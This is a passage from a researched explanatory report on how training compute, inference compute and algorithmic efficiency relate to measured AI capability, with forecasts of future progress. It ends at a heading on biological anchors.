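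In 2022, researchers reported that some abilities, which they called "emergent", were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. On arithmetic problems, for example, the sudden rise disappeared when they gave partial credit for answers with some correct digits.

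That explains how a jump can appear on a chart without a jump inside the model, but all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A program that crashes on its last line may be worthless to its user, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. For such tasks, usefulness does jump, even though the underlying skill improved smoothly. Smoother scoring doesn't always remove the jump either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, it still showed models doing no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. Later work by Schaeffer and others, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the scoring method also affects how well researchers can predict test results from compute.

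The same arithmetic may help explain why time horizons grow so quickly. If a longer task simply has more steps, a model with 95 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps in a row. At 99 percent accuracy the number rises to about 69, and at 99.5 percent to about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so halvings at a steady pace could produce an exponential rise in the horizon, even though going from 99 to 99.5 percent adds only half a percentage point of accuracy. This applies only to the extent that a long task is a chain of independent steps, and real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

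## How closely training compute tracks measured ability

A clean test of how training compute affects ability would compare models that differ only in training compute. Developers rarely publish such tests, but they often release a family of models together, in several sizes and all trained with the same methods. Differences in score within a family probably come mostly from compute.

### Families of models trained the same way

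Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, all from Meta and each with four models. For each family they fitted the line

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Capability here is a score that combines results from multiple benchmarks. The slope k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and b is higher for model families with better training methods.

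The average k was 0.168. Ten times the compute raises the logarithm of compute by ln 10, or 2.30, so capability rises by 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39, or about 9 points on the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon, the horizon becomes exp(3.69 × 0.39), or about 4.2, times as long.

| Family | k | Capability gained from ten times the compute | Time horizon multiplied by |
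|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 4.2 |

More compute goes with more ability, but on both scales ability rises less than in proportion to compute. At the average slope, a hundred times the compute makes the horizon only about 17 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. The conversion to horizons is rough for these models because Ho and colleagues fitted it to a different and mostly more capable set of models.

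An earlier study with a similar method, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), also found a linear relationship between the logarithm of training compute and the main component of models' benchmark scores within each model family it examined. The logarithm of compute explained more than 90 percent of the variation in that component.

Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Ho and colleagues don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 slope is so much lower than the other two, and they warn that the true relation may not be a straight line. Individual models also deviate from the trend. In Epoch AI's table of index scores, the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scores 104.6, slightly below the 13-billion-parameter version's 105.6. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so the larger model may not be worse.

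### The same test with time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared compute directly with time horizons. They chose Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because training methods hardly vary within either family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

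They estimated a slope of about 0.454 for the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. The factor of 2.8 matches the LLaMA 3.1 row in the table, but the two studies share some models, so the match is not independent confirmation.

The data covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. However, the gains leveled off for the largest models.

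Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The smallest model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that about 20 per parameter was best for a fixed amount of training compute, so much of the small model's compute did little to lower its loss. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by using Hoffmann's formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the least compute that could have reached it. By the corrected version of that formula, a model with the best balance of parameters and tokens could match the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with about a sixth of its compute, and the 405-billion-parameter model's loss with about nine tenths. The adjustment raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 percent.

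Some of the leveling off remained. A curve that bends downward fitted the adjusted data slightly better than a straight line and explained 97.2 percent of the variation. The published index shows a similar bend. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times the compute and added 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took nearly six times the compute and added only 3.5. The gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from about 11 points to under 5. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two model families as decisive evidence for either shape.

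### Hundreds of models at once

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed a larger sample of models, 809 in all, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, they separated the effect of compute from the effects of release period and developer.

Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds. A model scoring 50 percent would rise to about 69 percent, and one scoring 90 percent to about 95 percent.

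Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in performance across all the models, and 45 percent among the major developers' models. Some developers consistently got more from their compute than others, and efficiency also varied widely between models from the same developer. After adjusting for period and developer, the study found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Given the study's slope relating compute to performance, two models with identical training compute could therefore score 50 and 78 percent.

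Among the highest-scoring models of each period, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. The two results are compatible because the best model's compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 during the study, enough to outweigh most differences in efficiency. Those differences matter much more among smaller models with similar compute. Mertens and colleagues also find that growth in compute alone could account for the whole improvement in the top score. This finding is easier to interpret than the percentage, which depends on the starting point for the comparison.

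Compute may predict the best score developers can reach better than it predicts a particular model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models to estimate a near-maximum score for each amount of pre-training compute (the compute used to learn from text before any further training). It fits this boundary to earlier models and checks it against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the boundary differed from the expected share by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, however, the boundary kept rising as later models achieved scores that earlier models with the same compute had not.

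### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models are a clear exception to the link between training compute and ability at the frontier. If training compute had kept growing as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 instead probably used less than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so this is an outside estimate.

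GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.0. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that 12.4-point gain would normally take more than 20 times as much compute.

The extra compute used for GPT-4.5 seems to have helped about as much as expected, although OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its next model. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 also scores 11 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. Some of the improvement presumably came from better methods, since GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4.

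Models trained with less compute broke the pattern too. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, according to an estimate in a comment on the LessWrong thread *how to update if pre training is dead*. That is 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5, yet Kimi K2 scores 140.6, which is 3 points higher. It also scores nearly 12 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which was released a year earlier and used more than ten times as much compute. This second comparison doesn't depend on guesses about OpenAI's compute.

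Progress also sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Those models were already improving for reasons other than compute, but reasoning greatly widened the gap between compute and ability.

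### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, which is part of *post-training*, the stage after pre-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute to about a tenth without losing performance.

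To illustrate the saving, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model. The estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark, but it shows how a small part of total compute can have a large effect on ability.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained base as its ordinary model V3, which allows a more direct comparison. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI, and R1 scores 139.7. A gain of that size would take about five times the training compute at the average slope for Meta's model families.

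R1 also writes out much longer reasoning for each problem, so the comparison includes the effect of inference compute. This effect is older than language models, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives examples from games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second and relied on hand-written rules, so its training compute would be a very poor measure of how well it played. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, but it was much stronger when it searched ahead than when its network chose moves without search.

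A model's score therefore depends on how much inference compute the testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with a range of budgets. At the largest budget, newer models scored higher than older ones on most of the benchmarks. For a set of cybersecurity puzzles, the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model beat every older one. On HealthBench, a medical test, it was only 0.07. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. They gained more than older models from further compute on some benchmarks but not on others.

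Reinforcement learning may not weaken the link between training compute and ability forever. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that post-training compute was growing fast enough to soon make up a large share of the total. Once it does, tripling post-training compute will take nearly as much additional compute as tripling the whole training budget, and large gains will again require large increases in total compute.

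### Distillation and data quality

In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities, but its compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore look unusually efficient.

Ho and colleagues excluded models they believed to be distilled from their main analysis. They say they couldn't identify all of them because developers often don't disclose distillation. For example, they think OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the distilled models added a Qwen 2.5 family to the analysis and changed the average k only from 0.168 to 0.163. Distillation may therefore affect comparisons between unrelated models more than the slope within a family.

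Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, causes a similar accounting problem. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data. The standard formula, 6 × N × D, assigns the same compute to a token of carefully checked mathematics as to a token of advertising copy.

Better data can raise ability without raising the compute figure. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on filtered web pages and synthetic text. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and scores 117 on the ECI, compared with 114 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The margins of error overlap, and Phi-3-mini, the newer model, may have benefited from improvements other than better data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, but their method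 can't separate the effect of data quality from the effects of distillation, fine-tuning or good engineering. It also doesn't show whether the training text made a model more capable in general or only better at questions like those on the test.

Figures for a final training run also leave out the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on press coverage, that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development overall probably took more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

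### A measure with both kinds of compute

Since a developer can trade training compute against inference compute, one remedy is to count both. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose the measure

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute),

where a and b are weights. If the weights are equal, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP on a task has the same value as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10¹⁵. They suggest it mainly for regulation, because rules such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP count only training and may underrate a model that reasons at length.

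They call the measure imperfect and don't estimate the weights. The weights probably vary by task, since extra reasoning helps more with a mathematical proof than with recalling a date. The formula also implies that enough inference compute can make up for any lack of training, so even a tiny model could do anything if it ran for long enough. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a similar trade-off but more realistically limits how far inference compute can extend a model's ability.

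The developer fixes a model's training compute before release, but users can choose a different amount of inference compute for each task. A regulator who wanted a single value for the model would also have to assume a standard or maximum inference budget. That value would still not account for distillation or data quality.

### Missing compute figures

Researchers can study the link between compute and ability only in models where they know both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked the public record for 62 models up to August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed, meaning the developer doesn't let others download them, and 35 were open.

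| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the sample's 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, so only seven models had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Costa could draw a line through those seven points, but he warns against treating it as a causal relation or a stable law.

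This is a preprint by a single author, who chose the 62 models himself, partly for the analysis he had hoped to do. He says the sample is not a census, and a different selection would give different percentages. His count of open models covers only horizons in METR's published series, so it leaves out the informal Llama measurements that Whitfill and colleagues used. But the counts are simple, he has published the data behind them, and they fit what other researchers report. Ho and colleagues, for instance, had to take their slopes entirely from Meta's open models.

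The gaps depend on which companies disclose information and when, so estimates of the effect of compute come mostly from open or older models. Forecasters usually want to apply these estimates to the newest closed models.

Changes to the tests can also distort the trend. Costa compared seven models with horizons from both the old and new versions of METR's task set, and found that doubling the horizon on the old version corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that combined the two versions without adjustment could show faster progress than either version alone.

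### When compute and algorithms improve together

The link between compute and ability looks stronger over time than within a single model family. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons between 2018 and 2025, so ten times the compute went with roughly ten times the horizon. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the same increase went with 2.8 times the horizon. Better algorithms in later models explain part of the difference.

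The same thing happens when researchers pool models from different dates. Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 across all the models with compute estimates, compared with 0.168 within model families. They regard the higher figure as biased because it includes some of the gains from better training methods.

Adjusting for release date can't fully solve this, because newer models also tend to be larger. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date alone explained about half the variation in the main factor behind models' benchmark scores. Adding training compute did not strengthen the adjustment, probably because the two variables overlap heavily. For this reason, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release date as a predictor, treating it as a rough summary of compute and algorithms combined.

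To see why the separation matters, suppose that every year training compute grows tenfold and an ability index rises by 14 points. All three explanations in the table fit those facts perfectly.

| Points per year from compute | Points per year from better algorithms | Points per year if training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

While both trends continue, a forecaster can extend the line without knowing which row is right. Once compute growth changes, the rows lead to different forecasts, and the forecaster can't tell which is right using data from a period of steady growth.

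The largest models were often not the best ones, so a match between growth in the largest training runs and growth in measured ability can mislead. Epoch AI says that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that would add about 6 points a year to the ECI, the same as the actual pace of models without reasoning. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. A threefold increase would add only about 4 points in total, and o3, one of Epoch AI's examples, scores 21 points above GPT-4.

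Ability can also affect compute, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more of it. Researchers also use compute to run experiments that help them find better algorithms. Comparisons within a model family leave out this benefit because they hold algorithms fixed. They may be the best guide to the effect of a larger training run but still understate what a larger overall computing budget achieves.

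Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast on that second benefit. In their model,

growth of horizon = slope × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency),

where each growth rate is the yearly change in a logarithm. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments. If all compute then grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Allowing for the work of human researchers changes this only slightly, to a drop of about 45 percent.

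The assumption rules out AI systems taking over research and improving algorithms quickly without more compute. If that happened, a slowdown in compute would matter much less. We can't test the assumption against the historical trends, because algorithmic efficiency and compute for experiments both rose throughout.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a possible slowdown using OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, they would reach it seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

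The dates also depend on the shape of the curve within the two families. A one-week horizon at 50 percent success arrives two years late with a straight line and seven years late with a curve that bends downward, which fits the data slightly better.

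## Effective compute and the measurement of better algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast adds the growth of training compute to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Many forecasters combine the two into *effective compute*, which counts a model built with better methods as if it had used more compute. Raw compute doesn't measure the gains from better methods. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

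The calculation starts with an efficiency factor, which compares how much compute two sets of methods need for the same result:

efficiency factor = compute needed with a reference year's methods ÷ compute needed with current methods.

Then

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute.

Suppose reaching a certain test score took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2024 and takes 10²⁴ with those of 2025. The efficiency factor for 2025, relative to 2024, is 3, so a 2025 run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. If methods improve at the same rate for another year, the factor for 2026 is 9. A developer whose largest run grew from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 10²⁶ in 2026 has increased its raw compute fivefold and its effective compute 45-fold. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year instead of threefold, the factor for 2026 is 36 and effective compute has grown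 180-fold. The result depends heavily on the annual rate, and published estimates of that rate range from under twofold to about 60-fold.

### Measuring the rate

The most direct way to measure improvement in algorithms is to pick an old result and find how little compute now achieves it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs took 44 times less compute, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

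Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that how much better algorithms seem to contribute depends on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. For a hard target, they might need an enormous amount of compute, and algorithms seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

For language models, researchers can use loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) replaces the numbers of parameters and tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with "effective" numbers that grow by a fixed percentage each year. If better methods made each parameter worth 1.5 times as much after a year and each token 1.8 times as much, a developer could reach the same loss with 1.5 times fewer parameters and 1.8 times fewer tokens, and so with 2.7 times less compute (1.5 × 1.8). The study fitted the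 modified formula to data from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a similar rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

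These loss-based figures leave out most of what post-training adds. Ho and colleagues instead used their equation capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b, where b reflects training methods. They set k to 0.168, the average slope for Meta's model families. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

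That sixfold rate has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because the slope, k, is so uncertain. A lower slope raises the rate in two ways. Compute contributes less to ability, so more of the past improvement must have come from better methods, and each point of that improvement is equivalent to a larger multiple of compute. The rate is fourfold a year with the LLaMA 2 slope and twentyfold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

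*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimates. It uses several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it takes the first model to reach that score and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score falls. The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

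| Estimate | Result held fixed | Years | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | 2012–2023 | nearly 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score | 2023–2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Level on an index | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

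### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's post measures how fast developers catch up with an earlier frontier, and it distinguishes this from how fast better methods push the frontier forward. Catching up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from a model that has reached it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The two training runs together took 103 percent of BERT's compute, so the thirtyfold gain in efficiency applies only once BERT exists. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't let a developer reach a higher one with the same compute.

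Distillation probably doesn't account for most of the gap, though. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, their estimate changed only from sixfold to fivefold.

Better training data may account for more of the gain. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds so large a gain hard to explain by changes in design, because the two models don't look very different, and suggests that much of it came from filtered and synthetic text. If developers choose text that resembles the benchmarks, an efficiency factor calculated from benchmark scores will overstate the gain on other tasks.

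Some of the apparent saving in training compute also comes from using more inference compute. MIRI's post compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which amounts to a reduction of roughly fortyfold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses many more tokens and costs more to run.

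MIRI's method is also sensitive to errors, because a model whose compute is underestimated will look like the most efficient one and set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong database entries. Even in the final version, the rates for individual score levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is a good reason to distrust any exact figure. A commenter blamed the high average on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, that had started some of the trends. Removing both lowered the average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

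The lower estimates have problems as well. The 2024 study of loss assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, but Mertens and colleagues found large differences between them. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could greatly change the estimate, perhaps making the rate of progress nine times slower. Epoch AI's own guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though the post says the answer might be different on another day.

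### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates give one efficiency factor for each year, which assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They removed improvements one at a time from a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the gains from different improvements can overlap.

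Adding other innovations from published studies still left the total gain below 100-fold for small models. The 2024 study of loss implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the difference could come from scale, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and adopting Hoffmann and colleagues' balance of parameters and tokens contributed a factor of 3.7. Those two changes multiply to about 1,300, leaving only 2.6-fold for everything else they counted, or about 9 percent a year over 11 years.

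A single invention whose advantage grows with scale can look like repeated inventions. Suppose a new design cuts compute by a factor of 10 compared with an old one on runs of 10²¹ FLOP, and by a factor of 100 on runs of 10²⁴, and developers make their runs ten times larger each year. Over three years the measured efficiency factor rises from 10 to 100, or about 2.2-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything in that time. A researcher who used the new design as the baseline, instead of the old one, would measure no algorithmic progress over those three years.

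If compute stopped growing, the part of algorithmic progress that depends on scale would stop too, so a forecast that treats algorithmic progress as a separate trend would be too high. Effective compute would also overstate how much small developers benefit from methods whose gains depend on scale.

However, the evidence for this comes from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI describes the authors as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out post-training and didn't test better data. Scale can't explain all recent progress either, since GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 but was probably trained with less compute.

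### Is effective compute circular?

Researchers usually infer the efficiency factor from how well models perform, and forecasters then use effective compute to predict how well models will perform. Ho and colleagues' equation shows why this can be circular. If b₀ is the value of b in the reference year, then

effective compute = training compute × exp((b − b₀)/k).

The reference year's equation predicts a capability of k × ln(effective compute) + b₀. Substituting the formula for effective compute gives k × ln(training compute) + b, which is the capability score used to calculate effective compute, so the prediction always matches that score, whatever caused it.

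For example, suppose two models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and score 1.6 and 2.1. The efficiency factor between them is exp(0.5/0.168), or about 20, so the higher-scoring model has about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, with the other model's methods as the reference. Its greater effective compute doesn't explain its higher score, because we calculated the factor of 20 from the scores.

Economists have a similar difficulty measuring productivity growth, which they often calculate as the growth in output that labor and capital don't explain. Anything they leave out or measure badly ends up in the result. The efficiency factor likewise includes the effects of longer reasoning, training aimed at particular tests, and mistakes in compute estimates.

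A forecaster can avoid this circularity by fixing the rate in advance. If methods are predicted to become three times as efficient over the next year and the largest training run to grow fivefold, effective compute is predicted to grow 15-fold. At the 9 points per tenfold increase found within model families, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index should then rise by about 11 points. A rise of 3 points or 25 points would count against the forecast.

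MIRI's post includes a forecast of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. The post's author predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80 percent range from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter predicted around 3 × 10²³, with a range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the figure would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside the author's range but outside the commenter's, so the commenter's forecast is the stricter test.

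Fixing the rate works only if the forecaster estimates it from earlier models and doesn't adjust it after seeing the new ones. The ability scale also has to stay the same, and MIRI's post predicts that the makeup of the index will change. Finally, someone has to know how much compute the new models used, which Costa found was often impossible for closed models.

Even then, a correct forecast supports only the combined effect of compute and algorithms, because errors in the two can cancel out. To test the efficiency factor itself, researchers need experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, which change the methods while controlling compute. They could also measure the factor on loss and check whether it predicts scores on tests not used in the estimate.

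### Cheaper old tasks and new ones

An efficiency factor measured on an old task may not be enough to predict when AI will manage a new one. Matching GPT-2 now takes 700 times less compute, but we can infer little from this about what the largest models can do. The same factor applies to them only if the new methods help as much at the frontier as they do at GPT-2's level.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress in a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Standard economic models of research treat the two as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

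In his model, research needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can rise to at most about six times what people would produce alone, however cheap the AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do nearly every task but the available compute supplies only as much work as the human staff, output can at most double. The sixfold limit depends on an assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, which no one has estimated directly.

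Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of researchers. This would require both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. For efficiency he combines four estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold |
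| Training compute for a given language-model loss | 2.7-fold |
| Training compute for a given accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold |
| The part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale | 1.09-fold |

He gives half the weight to the first estimate, because his model concerns the cost of running AI researchers, and gets an overall rate of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the 1 that the model requires. The 95 percent interval for this figure runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely limit. Progress keeps speeding up in 49 percent of his simulations, which he warns is not a probability. Uncertainty about the efficiency rate affects that result more than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined.

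Three of the four estimates concern training, although the model is about running costs. An AI model can be cheaper to train and more expensive to run, as Alibaba's newer model was. This difference can seem unimportant when the rates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources, the first for training compute and the last for the price of running models.

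The line between efficiency and capability also depends on how one divides tasks. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, so an AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research projects has gained no capability in his sense. Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish narrow abilities that help optimize AI research benchmarks from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Effective compute measured on the narrow abilities could grow quickly while the broad ones improved much less.

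Yearly rates from different tasks can't simply be multiplied either. If new methods cut the compute needed for arithmetic tenfold one year and the compute needed for translation tenfold the next, neither has fallen a hundredfold.

The rate at which old tasks become cheaper is most useful for predicting how soon more developers can afford an existing ability. For predicting new abilities, the more relevant measure is how much the best models would improve if training compute stayed fixed. Ho and colleagues put this at about 0.3 capability points a year, a little over half the actual pace of 0.55, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the slope. When they directly compared models trained with similar compute, the median gain was 0.4 points a year, but the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

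## Forecasts built on compute, and how they have fared

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI compared the brain's operations per second with the falling price of computers. Later forecasts estimate the compute needed for training, or make no comparison with the brain.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second and wrote in 1998 that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 and that a machine would pass Turing's imitation game by 2029.

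By 2015 the fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, had exceeded both figures, but no program had anything like a person's range of abilities. This shows that the date hardware reaches a given speed can be a poor guide to when machines will match human abilities. It doesn't refute either forecast, because both men were predicting when cheap computers would reach those figures. The cheap computer Kurzweil predicted is also late, since an H100 chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and still falls short of his figure for the brain.

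Both forecasts also concerned only the computing power needed to run a finished program, not the compute needed to train one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

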